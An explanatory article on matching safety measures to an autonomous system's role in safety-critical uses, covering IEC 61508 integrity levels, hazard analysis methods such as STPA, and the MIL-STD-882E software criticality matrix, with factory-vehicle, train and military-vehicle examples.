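# Linking safety measures to the role an autonomous system plays in a safety-critical application

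## Why the same system needs different safeguards in different roles

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues a goal in a changing environment without step-by-step direction from a person. In a safety-critical application, where a mistake can injure or kill someone, engineers have to decide which protections to put around the system, how thoroughly to develop and test it, and what rules its operators should follow. These decisions depend largely on the system's role: what it does, how much authority it has over hazardous equipment, and who or what can correct it in time. No single named method derives a set of safeguards from a role, but military, industrial, aviation, medical and automotive standards, EU law, and research on safety architectures each provide part of one.

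A factory might use driverless vehicles to carry pallets, each with a camera and a neural network trained on labelled images to detect people. On some vehicles, the detector only logs when someone comes too close, and a safety manager reads the log at the end of each week. If the detector misses a person, the log lacks an entry, but the vehicle moves as it would have anyway. Missing entries can still do harm slowly, for instance if the manager concludes that a crossing is quiet and raises the speed limit there. On other vehicles, the detector slows the vehicle near people, and a separate laser scanner can stop it. If the detector misses someone, the vehicle approaches them at full speed and relies on the scanner to stop it. The remaining vehicles have no scanner and only the detector can apply the brakes, so a miss very likely causes a collision.

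Every vehicle runs the same network, which makes the same mistakes at the same rate. The consequences of those mistakes depend on the vehicle's role, and so does the amount of safety engineering a reasonable person would want before walking past the vehicle.

### The basic vocabulary

Most of the terms come from functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. In a basic guide to that standard, IEC (2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade.

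A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm, in this case a blade still turning under an open cover. Severity is how bad the worst credible harm would be. In the guide's example, it could be an amputated hand or only a bruise. Risk combines severity with the probability of the harm, according to the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs's glossary. That probability depends partly on exposure. An operator might lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month, and the guide calls for more reliable protection in the first case.

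A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. For the blade, the function is to cut power to the motor and stop the blade with a brake within one second when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more. Every lift of the cover is a demand, an occasion on which the function has to act. The guide derives what the function must do (5 mm, one second) from a hazard analysis, and how reliable it must be from a risk assessment. Engineers need both, because even a perfectly reliable brake would not prevent injuries if it took three seconds to stop the blade.

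"Safety measure" is a wider term that covers anything that reduces risk, including a device, a software mechanism, a development activity, a test or an operating rule. Many safety measures are not safety functions. The guide compares two ways to keep an electric motor from overheating dangerously. A temperature sensor that cuts the power is functional safety, but insulation that withstands the heat is not, though it may protect against the same hazard. IEC puts such inherently safe design ahead of added safety functions. This order matters when deciding how good a person detector has to be, because a fence might be enough.

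An independent safeguard still works when the system it protects against has failed. The laser scanner on the factory vehicle looks like one, but if the scanner and detector share a power supply or a brake controller, one fault can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. To guard against it, HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, recommends different technologies, separate utilities, separate maintenance and test procedures, and physical distance between the protections. It also prefers simple devices to complex ones.

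### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades the reliability of a safety function in four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. Each level has two numerical bands. One is for functions that rarely have to act, and gives the average probability that the function fails dangerously when it is needed. The other is for functions that act often or continuously, and gives the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The instrument maker PR electronics lists both bands and cites IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard.

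| Level | Rare demands: probability of failure per demand | Frequent or continuous demands: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The guide assigns SIL 2 to the blade's interlock. That level allows fewer than one failure per hundred demands if demands are rare, or less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years of continuous running) if they are frequent.

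The two scales exist because failure causes harm differently in each case. An emergency valve may sit idle for a year with an unnoticed fault, so the relevant measure is the average probability that it fails when needed. Periodic proof tests look for such hidden faults, and The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) shows how imperfect testing and common causes of failure affect that probability. A function in continuous use has no idle period, and its failure may itself lead to the hazard, so the relevant measure is its failure rate. The columns differ by a factor of 10,000 hours, a little over a year, so they describe about the same risk for a function that has to act roughly once a year.

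For rare demands the required level follows from a short formula, which Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* sets out:

PFD = h / d

PFD is the average probability of failure on demand, d is how often demands occur, and h is the tolerable rate of the hazardous event. If a demand comes once in ten years and the tolerable rate is one event in 2,000 years, the function may fail in up to 0.5% of demands, which is SIL 2. If demands come once a year instead, the limit drops to 0.05%, which is SIL 3.

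Demands on a protection system often come from the ordinary control system. HSE points out that failures of a control system with no safety function of its own can raise the demand rate on the protection behind it. This applies to the detector that slows the vehicle. It may be classed as "not safety-related", but each person it misses is another demand on the scanner, and a poor enough detector can raise the SIL the scanner must meet.

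A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to actuator, so the interlock's SIL 2 covers the switch, the circuit, the contactors, the motor and the brake. Buying a "SIL 2 detector" therefore does not by itself make the stop function SIL 2. When one system performs several safety functions with different SILs, the whole system must meet the requirements of the highest unless the functions are sufficiently independent. This is also a reason to keep software that only logs near misses well apart from software that stops the vehicle.

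The failure targets are also weaker guarantees than they seem. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the second edition of the standard, does not allow claims of a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ per demand or a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single safety-related system, on the ground that relatively complex systems cannot currently do better. It also says that nobody can generally quantify the probability of systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or software. A developer who meets all the standard's requirements may still claim the target. For software, a SIL therefore mostly reflects how rigorously people worked and only indirectly how often the software will fail, which is one reason the scale is difficult to apply to machine learning.

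The standard does not assign a SIL to any particular function either. It offers methods for finding one and leaves the choice to industry committees and designers. Draft definitions for the third edition, in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), add terms for artificial intelligence and separate high demand from continuous demand. The final text of the software part reached the formal approval stage on 1 June 2026, according to DPS's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a catalogue entry from the Albanian standards body. In *Standards Development*, The 61508 Association says it expects the new edition in early 2027.

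### What a role is not

People often describe a system by its technology, its degree of autonomy or its industry, and then assume that they have described its role.

Technology is the easiest factor to separate from role, because the factory detector uses the same network in three roles. Under IEC's guide, any system that carries out a safety function is safety-related, whatever technology it uses. A relay can be the last protection, while a neural network might only keep records. Technology matters later, when engineers ask how the system is likely to fail and which tests would reveal the failure, but it does not determine how much safety depends on the system.

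A system's degree of autonomy may sound like a measure of danger, but it does not show how much authority the system has or whether other safeguards are present. Müller, Jung and colleagues, in *Safeguarding autonomous systems*, call a system autonomous if it systematically achieves its objectives without outside intervention, despite an uncertain environment. The detector that only keeps records fits that description fairly well, since it works all week without help, yet it has no authority over anything. In contrast, IEC's guide lists a decision-support tool "where erroneous results affect safety" as an example of a safety-related system, although such a tool moves nothing and waits for a person to act. Autonomy and role do overlap in one respect, because a system that works alone has no person nearby to correct it, and the chance of correction is part of the role.

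A system's industry determines which safety standard applies to it, but not what job it does. The guide's examples include the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant and the interlock that controls the dose of a radiotherapy machine, which do much the same job in industries that otherwise have little in common. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not apply to medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 series, but the interlock's job is the same under either. Conversely, a single factory vehicle may carry a logger, a speed controller and an emergency stop, which do different jobs but all count as industrial robotics.

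### Failures and insufficiencies

The word "failure" suggests that something broke, as when a camera cable comes loose or a memory chip loses a bit. Pepperl+Fuchs defines a random failure as one that occurs at an unpredictable time because hardware mechanisms wear down a component. The SIL calculations above handle random failures well.

A person detector can also let a vehicle run into someone while every part of it works as built. For example, if a worker crouches behind a pallet in poor light, a network trained on few images of people in that posture may report an empty aisle. This is called an insufficiency, meaning that the system does what its developers built it to do, but that is not good enough for the situation. Müller and colleagues credit ISO/PAS 21448, a specification that road-vehicle engineers use, with adding this view of the whole function to the component-centred view of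 IEC 61508.

The boundary between the two is not always clear. IEC's guide lists incorrect specifications and missing requirements among the causes of dangerous failure, so a developer who forgot to require the detection of crouching people has, in IEC's terms, caused a systematic failure. With a learned detector, however, there is often no specific requirement that the developers forgot. They used machine learning because nobody can write down what a person looks like in every posture, garment and light.

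Component failures and insufficiencies need different remedies. A second camera and a second computer help when the first ones break, but if both computers run the same network, both miss the crouching worker. A self-test can find a dead camera, but not a confident wrong answer based on images from a healthy one. Protection against an insufficiency comes from a safeguard that senses the world in some other way (such as a laser scanner, which does not rely on what a person looks like), a restriction on where and when the vehicle may drive, or better data and testing. How much of this is justified again depends on the role. If the detector only supplies a log, an insufficiency leaves a gap in the statistics. If the detector alone applies the brakes, the worker can be hit even though no component has failed.

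### How the research literature sorts safety measures

Several systematic reviews classify the many safety measures that researchers have proposed for autonomous and AI-based systems. The largest considered here is *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems* by Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues (2022). Their search had no start date and ran up to 26 August 2022. It returned 5,090 references, of which they kept 329 for the question of how to show that an AI-based system is safe. After reading these in full, they judged 115 to be of weak relevance. They sort the measures into five approaches: black-box testing, safety envelopes, fail-safe AI, analysis of a model's internals together with explainable AI, and a safety process across the life cycle.

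In *Artificial Intelligence in Safety-critical Systems*, Wang and Chung selected 92 of 3,087 papers and sorted them by AI technique, from decision trees to reinforcement learning. They grouped the techniques under three themes: interpretable methods, explanations of what a model does, and safe learning. Müller and colleagues searched publications from January 2016 to April 2020, included 204 and discussed 40. After a general chapter on architectures, they organized their chapters by vehicle type or domain (ground, water, air, industrial robots, medicine). Their discussion regroups everything under five tasks, including monitoring, safe action planning and risk assessment. Shrestha (2021), in *Methods to ensure software safety for safety-critical autonomous systems*, also sorts by type of technique.

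None of the four organizes its safety measures by the system's role. Silva Neto and colleagues come closest, because they sort papers partly by what the AI is for before discussing measures. They distinguish AI that helps engineers with safety analysis outside the running system (414 papers) from AI that performs safety-critical functions. They found 487 papers that use AI in such functions without evidence of a safety assessment and 329 that address the assessment, although some papers fall into several groups. They also describe how AI's role has changed. In the 1980s, expert systems looked for faults in nuclear power plants and reported them to operators, who decided what to do. From the early 2000s, researchers increasingly put AI inside the control loop. But the five approaches do not distinguish between these roles, so readers have to work out for themselves whether, for example, a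 system that only gives advice needs a safety envelope.

A narrower survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, also separates AI in the product from AI that assists safety engineers. It calls the literature "vast and fragmented", and Wang and Chung also use the word "fragmented".

Sorting by technique is sensible for researchers who develop techniques, but it makes these reviews awkward to use for allocating safety measures, which was not their purpose. The chapter on aircraft by Müller and colleagues, for example, includes a parachute system that triggers when a drone loses height, an assistant that helps to schedule take-offs and landings, and software that replans a quadcopter's path when it predicts a collision. These systems are grouped together because they all involve flying, although the first is a last protection, the second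 an adviser and the third a controller.

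## Describing the role before choosing any measure

Since none of these reviews sorts measures by role, whoever allocates the measures has to work out the role first. A whole vehicle is too large a unit for this, because one vehicle may log, steer and brake. The description therefore takes one function at a time and records:

1. what the function outputs, such as a log entry, a warning or a brake command
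2. what acts on that output, whether a person, another program or a motor
3. which hazard a wrong, missing or late output contributes to
4. how long there is to correct the output before it leads to harm
5. who or what can correct it within that time

The detector's output is a signal that a person is near, which the speed controller uses to slow the factory vehicle. If the signal is missing, the vehicle approaches the person at full speed. At 2 m/s, with the person standing 6 m ahead, the miss must be corrected within three seconds, minus the time the brakes need. The laser scanner can do that, but a supervisor watching a screen in another building probably cannot, even if the job description makes the supervisor responsible.

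The first two entries usually come from design documents, but the other three require analysis. In functional hazard assessment, analysts start from the functions and work out what happens when each goes wrong. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they start from the accidents to prevent and work back to the commands that could cause them.

### Functional hazard assessment

The name comes from aviation, but railway engineers work in much the same way. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025), from the EU-funded research partnership Europe's Rail, examines 45 functions in three onboard modules for automatic train operation without a driver. One drives the train, another reacts to incidents in place of the driver and attendant, and the third stores and exchanges route and train data.

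For each output of each function, the team considered five failures: the output appears when it should not, fails to appear, comes early, comes late or is incorrect. They then traced the effect of each failure, such as a traction request that is too large, on the function, its module, and the train and railway. A failure's severity is that of the worst accident it could cause, so one that could derail a passenger train counts as catastrophic.

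The team then looked for barriers outside the automatic system that could prevent the accident or make it less severe. These included technical barriers, such as the separate train protection system that brakes a speeding train, and human ones, such as staff who check for remaining passengers before a train goes out of service. The team also counted physical conditions. For example, a train standing at a platform without its holding brake rolls away only if the track slopes.

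These barriers affect how often the function may fail. A function whose failure could be catastrophic starts with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and one whose failure could kill a very small number of people starts with 10⁻⁷. The team can relax the limit for every fully independent barrier.

Working upwards from a list of functions leaves gaps. Europe's Rail notes that the method cannot find hazards that arise from operations rather than from the failure of a listed function. The team lacked detailed descriptions of how staff couple trains or talk to passengers in an emergency, so it left those points unresolved. Perception was also another team's task, although detecting an obstacle and reacting to it may form a single safety function.

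### STPA, worked on a train's braking command

STPA treats safety as a matter of control, so it can find hazards that arise when every component works as built. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides it into four steps. Analysts name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, model who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and find scenarios that would explain those actions. A control action is unsafe if, in a particular context and a worst-case environment, it leads to a hazard. This can happen in four ways:

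- the controller does not provide the action
- the controller provides it when it should not, or provides the wrong amount
- the controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the action stops too soon or lasts too long

The Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka, is a good example because two automatic functions will command the same brakes. Suzuki (2025) analysed the operator's plan to automate driving from around 2028, with a driver still in the cab, in *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement for Semi-Automatic Train Operation*. Automatic train control (ATC) keeps trains apart and brakes any train about to exceed its speed limit. Automatic train operation (ATO) will accelerate and brake to keep the timetable. Suzuki reconstructed the design from public information, so the real system may differ.

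For the first step, Suzuki names injury and damage as the losses and lists six hazards, including too little distance from another train, derailment, and failure to stop where passengers can safely evacuate in an emergency.

The second step produces a diagram with commands running down and feedback running up. The operations control centre can send ATC an emergency stop or a temporary speed limit, and ATC can command the brakes. ATC receives the train's speed and position, the distance to the train ahead, and data on the track and the vehicle. The driver can also brake, but cannot switch ATC off.

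For the third step, the entries below apply the four types to ATC's braking command. They are illustrative, but the hazards are Suzuki's.

| Type | Unsafe braking command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | ATC does not brake when the train exceeds its limit behind a slower train | Too little distance |
| Provided | ATC stops the train in a tunnel while there is a fire on board | No safe place to evacuate |
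| Too late | ATC starts to brake when the train can no longer slow down enough for a curve | Derailment |
| Stopped too soon | ATC releases the brakes while the train is still above its limit | Too little distance or derailment |

The tunnel entry shows why the description should include context. Braking is nearly always the safe action for a train, and a list of component failures would probably omit a brake command that worked correctly.

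In the fourth step, analysts explain how each unsafe action could happen. ATC might fail to brake because a sensor reads too low, or its command might never reach the brakes. An unsafe action can also happen without any fault. If the control centre has no time to enter a speed restriction into the signalling system, it tells the driver by radio. ATC does not receive the spoken order, so it keeps the old limit, and ATO keeps driving by that limit until the driver brakes. At the line's top speed of 285 km/h, the train covers about 79 m every second. For this situation, the fifth entry in ATC's role description has to name the driver alone.

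The Europe's Rail procedure relaxes the requirement on a function if there is an independent barrier, whereas STPA keeps the unsafe action on its list despite existing safeguards. In the *STPA Handbook*'s example, an aircraft's automatic brake fails to act on landing. This failure stays on the list even though pilots may have a separate manual system, because in the worst case that system is insufficient or does not work. The approaches are compatible if analysts first list every unsafe action and then give credit only for safeguards they have checked.

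There is some evidence that STPA finds more problems than traditional failure-based methods. *System reliability analysis of interactions between ETCS, train drivers and dispatchers* compares it with one such method on a single procedure under the European Train Control System. STPA produced 70 loss scenarios, and the older method found four issues. These counts are hard to compare because STPA lists scenarios, and one weakness can produce several. It is more persuasive that STPA also found kinds of problems the older method did not, namely missing feedback and cases in which drivers and dispatchers had conflicting pictures of the situation.

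### Stages and levels of automation

A common way to describe automation is by how much of a task it takes over. In 2000, the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. On the researchers' ten-point scale for decisions, a computer at level 5 acts only if a person approves, while one at level 6 acts unless the person vetoes the decision within a limited time.

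The factory detector always automates the first two stages. When it only keeps a log, the safety manager decides and acts, but when it brakes the vehicle, software and machinery carry out all four stages. The model helps with the first two entries of a role description because it shows where a person takes over from the machine, but it does not identify the hazard or the time available. For example, ATC and ATO both cover all four stages and command the same brakes, but ATC prevents collisions while ATO keeps trains on time.

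Road-vehicle engineers more often use SAE J3016, a standard with six levels of driving automation. At Level 0, the driver does all the sustained driving. A Level 1 feature assists with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature assists with both, while the driver supervises. A Level 3 feature does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must take over on request. A Level 4 feature needs no such person within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for. A Level 5 feature needs no such person and is not limited to a particular domain.

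These levels describe who does the sustained driving, which makes them a poor basis for selecting safety measures. A car whose only automation is emergency braking is at Level 0 because the braking is a brief intervention, even though the system can brake hard without the driver's approval. A Level 4 taxi contains software that detects pedestrians, where a mistake can kill someone, and software that finds the quickest route, where a mistake may delay the passenger by five minutes.

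Railways have a similar scale, the grades of automation, which depend largely on which staff are on board. Europe's Rail analysed all 45 functions for the same two grades, driverless and unattended operation, but still had to set requirements for each function separately.

The grade does help with the fifth entry, because it indicates who is on board to correct a mistake. The driving module also runs in semi-automatic trains, which have a driver in the cab. Partly to stay compatible with those trains, its designers assumed that it needed only Basic Integrity, a level below SIL 1. The safety team could not conclude that this was enough for trains without a driver. The grade does not indicate how reliably a driver would correct the module.

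### From a system requirement to a learned component

"The vehicle must not hit anyone" is a sensible requirement for a vehicle, but to test a neural network alone, engineers must first translate it into a requirement on the network's output.

*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) shows part of this translation for a car's automatic emergency braking. At system level, the car must always keep a safe distance from the most important object ahead. At controller level, the braking controller must send a braking signal when the object is approaching and the controller detects an imminent collision. A controller that never detects anything would meet this requirement and still let the car crash, so detection needs its own requirement.

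AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method published in 2021, includes a procedure for setting a component's safety requirements. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) summarise its six stages in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. First, developers use descriptions of the system, its environment and the component to decide which safety requirements the component must meet, without yet assuming a particular technology. They then translate these into requirements that machine-learning engineers can build and test against. The other stages cover data, training, verification and deployment.

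An object detector's requirements depend on what a miss or a false alarm would cause. If the factory detector alone applies the brakes, its requirements might set the distance at which it must report a person, the longest acceptable delay, and the share of people it may miss in given postures and lighting. If it only keeps a log, delay hardly matters, and the miss rate only needs to be low enough for a useful weekly count.

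Imrie and colleagues extend AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The program chooses a sequence of actions, and a single action is often neither safe nor unsafe by itself. Its requirements therefore overlap with those of the whole system, and the overlap grows as the program controls more of it. For example, a program that drives the entire car shares more of the car's requirements than one that only steers.

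In their simulated example, the program has full control of a delivery vehicle, so all three system requirements apply to it unchanged. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage the cargo, and collide with an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The collision limit comes from an easily overlooked hazard, the danger to workers who have to recover a damaged vehicle.

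| Test | Reached goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development team, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.94 steps | 7.56% |
| Verification team, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.51 steps | 5.4% |
| Verification team, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 steps | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues judge that the vehicle passes the random trials but fails the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and they recommend returning to an earlier stage. The passes are also less certain than they appear. With 1,000 trials, the sampling error on the success rate is about plus or minus three percentage points, so 60.2% does not establish that the true rate is at least 60%. The zone requirement applies to every mission, but the table gives only averages. Many missions could take more than 20 steps even though the average is 16.

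AMLAS assumes the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves deriving them to the wider safety process. If the role description omits a hazard or relies on a driver who is not present, developers can complete all six of its stages and still have tested the component against the wrong requirements.

### Common errors in role descriptions

A role description based only on what designers intended can easily miss what the system actually does. ATO on the Shinkansen is intended to keep trains on the timetable, but Suzuki expects station stops to rely largely on it, and a train that overshoots may leave some of its doors beyond the platform. A description that mentioned only timekeeping would not reveal that hazard.

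A system's authority is easy to miss when it acts through other software. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, discuss software that adjusts other software while it runs. For example, a program that retunes a vehicle's brake controller never sends a brake command, but it can make the brakes too weak for the conditions. Diemert and Weber criticise earlier methods for analysing only the part being adjusted. They classify adaptations by their effect on safety functions, from those with no effect to those that nobody can show to be safe until the system is running. A claim that an adaptation has no effect on safety functions also needs evidence.

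Another error is to leave out data that other functions reuse. Europe's Rail assumes that data acquired by the driving module goes only to other functions in that module and never reaches any other safety-relevant function, even indirectly. If a developer later sends the same data to the door controls, a wrong value could contribute to a hazard that the original analysis did not consider. Because the team wrote the assumption down, the developer may notice that the new use violates it. The second entry should therefore list everything that reads the output, which usually means checking the system's interfaces as well as the function's own specification.

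Finally, analysts may count a safeguard that shares a sensor with the system it is supposed to correct. ATC and ATO both use the train's speed and position. If both get the speed from one sensor and it reads too low, ATO drives too fast and ATC does not brake. Separate sensors would not fully solve this, because ATO also takes its maximum speed from ATC. If that limit is too high, both functions will follow it. Europe's Rail likewise treats train protection as a complete and independent control of speeding only if staff have entered its data correctly. Before naming a safeguard in the fifth entry, analysts need to trace it to its sensors, stored data and power supply.

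## Grading the role by control and severity: MIL-STD-882E

A role description records what a function does and who can correct it, but not how much development and testing the function needs. To determine that, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers usually call MIL-STD-882E, grades each software function by the severity of the accident it could contribute to and by how much control it has over the hardware involved.

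MIL-STD-882E combines severity with probability for hazards in general, but its grade for software leaves out the probability that the software will fail. The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. Most software serves one application and has no useful failure history. Unlike IEC 61508, the standard therefore sets no numerical failure target that covers software.

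*MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) sets out the method in four steps. Engineers start from an identified hazard and its severity, decide how much control the software has over that hazard, read an index from a matrix, and check whether the developer has completed the tasks that go with the index. The same function can receive different grades for different hazards.

### Severity and control

The standard has four severity categories. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cause permanent total disability, and critical if it could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. It is marginal if it could cause an injury that leads to one or more lost working days, and negligible if any injury would lead to none. Each category also has thresholds for environmental damage and financial loss, so a loss of $10 million or more is catastrophic even if no one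 is hurt.

The degree of control has five software control categories:

1. Autonomous software controls hardware that could cause an accident, and nothing and nobody else can detect an error and intervene safely in time.
2. Semi-autonomous software also controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to detect an error and intervene. This category also covers displays that require an operator to act immediately to prevent or control an accident.
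3. Redundant fault tolerant software issues commands that take effect only when a person or another system completes them, and redundant, independent mechanisms protect against each hazardous condition. Software that supplies information for critical decisions also belongs here if it has several such protections behind it.
4. Influential software gives an operator information for decisions, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid an accident.
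5. Software with no safety impact has no control over such hardware. It neither supplies nor transmits information that matters for safety.

In the semi-autonomous category, the intervention must be "predetermined", so a chance warning from a passer-by does not count. The intervention comes from what the standard calls a "control entity", which need not be human. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) uses a similar term, "authorized entity", because designers of highly autonomous systems can no longer assume that a person is in control.

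Software that only displays a warning can belong in the same category as steering software with an independent stop. Suppose a remote driver relies on a screen to warn of people in the vehicle's path and must press a stop button as soon as the warning appears. If the warning software fails or responds late, the vehicle hits someone. The definition assumes that the driver has enough time to respond, so if the warning comes one second before impact, the analyst cannot count the driver as a safeguard. A screen that only suggests a shorter route is influential at most.

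### The matrix and the work it requires

Severity and control category together determine the software criticality index (SwCI). An index of 1 requires the most work, so the scale runs in the opposite direction from SILs.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | SwCI 1 | SwCI 1 | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | SwCI 1 | SwCI 2 | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 |
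| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | SwCI 2 | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 | SwCI 4 |
| 4. Influential | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 | SwCI 4 | SwCI 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | SwCI 5 | SwCI 5 | SwCI 5 | SwCI 5 |

Each index has a level of rigour, which is the minimum set of analysis and test tasks for the software. The last column below gives the risk level that applies if the developer does not complete these tasks.

| Index | Required tasks | Risk level if tasks are incomplete |
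|---|---|---|
| SwCI 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| SwCI 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| SwCI 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| SwCI 4 | Carry out safety-specific tests | Low |
| SwCI 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software does not affect safety | Not a safety matter |

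These descriptions are too short to put into a contract. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities (JS-SSA), expands them into 13 process tasks, from planning before the contract to assessing changes after the system enters service. JS-SSA warns that if the contract omits the developer's safety tasks, the programme will probably not meet the military's safety requirements.

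The matrix does not measure risk, though it looks like an ordinary risk matrix, because it ignores how often people are near the equipment. A vehicle on an empty test range gets the same index as one in a crowded depot if both could kill someone. Engineers account for exposure separately, when they assess the probability of the accident.

### When the developer does not complete the tasks

An incomplete task does not automatically stop a programme. The program manager records the software's contribution to system risk at the level in the table, then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal risk assessment for someone with the authority to accept that risk. For a High or Serious risk, a representative of the users must also formally agree.

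The recorded risk level depends on the index, not on any known defect, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. Missing tasks at SwCI 1 are recorded as a High risk, the same level as a fatal hazard that is likely to occur sometime in an item's life.

At Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre, *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026) specifies who can accept each level of risk. The centre's commander accepts High risks, and a group or division head accepts most Serious ones. Serious risks from software also go to the commander because the centre treats them as High.

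Once the tasks are complete, engineers use the results to reassess the hazard, since completion alone does not make the software acceptable. In-depth testing may well uncover causes that nobody had considered.

### Steering software with and without an independent stop

In this example, an unmanned ground vehicle carries supplies between two positions. The hazard is that its software steers it towards a soldier on foot. The table below grades several illustrative designs, first for a heavy vehicle that could kill the soldier and then for a light one, limited to walking pace, whose worst credible harm is permanent partial disability.

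| Design | Control category | Heavy vehicle (catastrophic) | Light vehicle (critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software steers, with no other protection | Autonomous | SwCI 1 | SwCI 1 |
| Software steers, with an independent stop that acts in time | Semi-autonomous | SwCI 1 | SwCI 2 |
| Software proposes each turn, a remote driver must confirm it, and redundant independent stops cover the hazard | Redundant fault tolerant | SwCI 2 | SwCI 3 |
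| Software suggests a route to a remote driver, who steers and does not need the suggestion to avoid people | Influential | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 |

On the heavy vehicle, the independent stop changes the category but not the index, so the developer still has to do the same work on the steering software, including code analysis. The stop lowers the probability of a death, and the hazard's risk assessment should reflect that. On the light vehicle, the same stop removes the need for code analysis.

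The stop earns this credit only if it acts in time. Suppose it detects a person 10 m ahead, takes half a second to react, and then slows the vehicle at 3 m/s². From 5 m/s, the vehicle needs about 6.7 m to stop. From 8 m/s, it needs about 14.7 m, which is too far, so the steering software returns to the autonomous category even though its code is unchanged. The stop may also contain software, which needs its own grade. The control categories do not distinguish software that can cause a hazard from software meant to prevent one, whereas ISO/IEC TR 5469 grades AI by its relation to the safety function.

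The standard is inconsistent about influential software. It defines the category using only "safety-related" information, a term it reserves for marginal and negligible accidents, but its matrix also has cells for influential software and catastrophic or critical accidents. Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, takes the definition literally and associates the category with minor harm. Anyone who applies that reading to a route planner that could contribute to a death needs to explain why the SwCI 3 tasks do not apply.

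### Checking the category with a fault tree

Engineers can easily disagree about how much protection a design has. Smith proposes a numerical check using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. The analyst assumes that the software always fails and calculates how often an accident would follow.

If nothing else protects against the hazard, the result is 1 and the software is autonomous. Otherwise, Smith assumes a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for each hardware mechanism and 10⁻³ for an operator. A display backed only by an operator gives 10⁻³, and two independent hardware mechanisms give 10⁻⁸. As a rule of thumb, results from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁸ indicate semi-autonomous software, and those from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² indicate redundant fault tolerant software.

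The supply vehicle with one stop comes out at 10⁻⁴, well within the semi-autonomous range. A second stop gives 10⁻⁸ only if the two stops are independent. If they share a power supply that fails once in 100,000 demands, the result is about 10⁻⁵, roughly a thousand times worse.

The check is good at identifying software with no other safeguard, but it is less reliable for finer distinctions. Smith's examples of semi-autonomous and redundant fault tolerant software with two hardware mechanisms both give 10⁻⁸, because the calculation does not account for whether someone or something has to complete the command, which is what decides between the two categories.

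Smith's assumption about operator error also looks optimistic. Arnold Engineering Development Complex puts the probability of human error in safety-critical applications between 0.001 and 0.1, and Smith's assumption is at the favourable end. At 0.1, the display would fall in a band that Smith's rule does not classify as either autonomous or semi-autonomous.

Smith also points out that adding hardware controls or operator checks can lower the control category and save the cost of tasks such as code analysis. This incentive is useful when it leads a team to fit a real stop, but it can also lead the team to overstate how effective an existing stop is.

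### Machine learning and the missing revision

A 2023 conference presentation published by NDIA, the US defence industry's association, points out that the 2012 text contains no guidance on artificial intelligence or machine learning. A learned steering function therefore goes through the same matrix as conventional software, but its control category may not be obvious. The standard's notes associate autonomous software with "interacting parallel processors" and semi-autonomous software with "no parallel processing". Neural networks commonly run on parallel hardware, so a literal reader might call a steering network autonomous even if it has a good independent stop. The main definitions are a better guide because they concern the opportunity to intervene.

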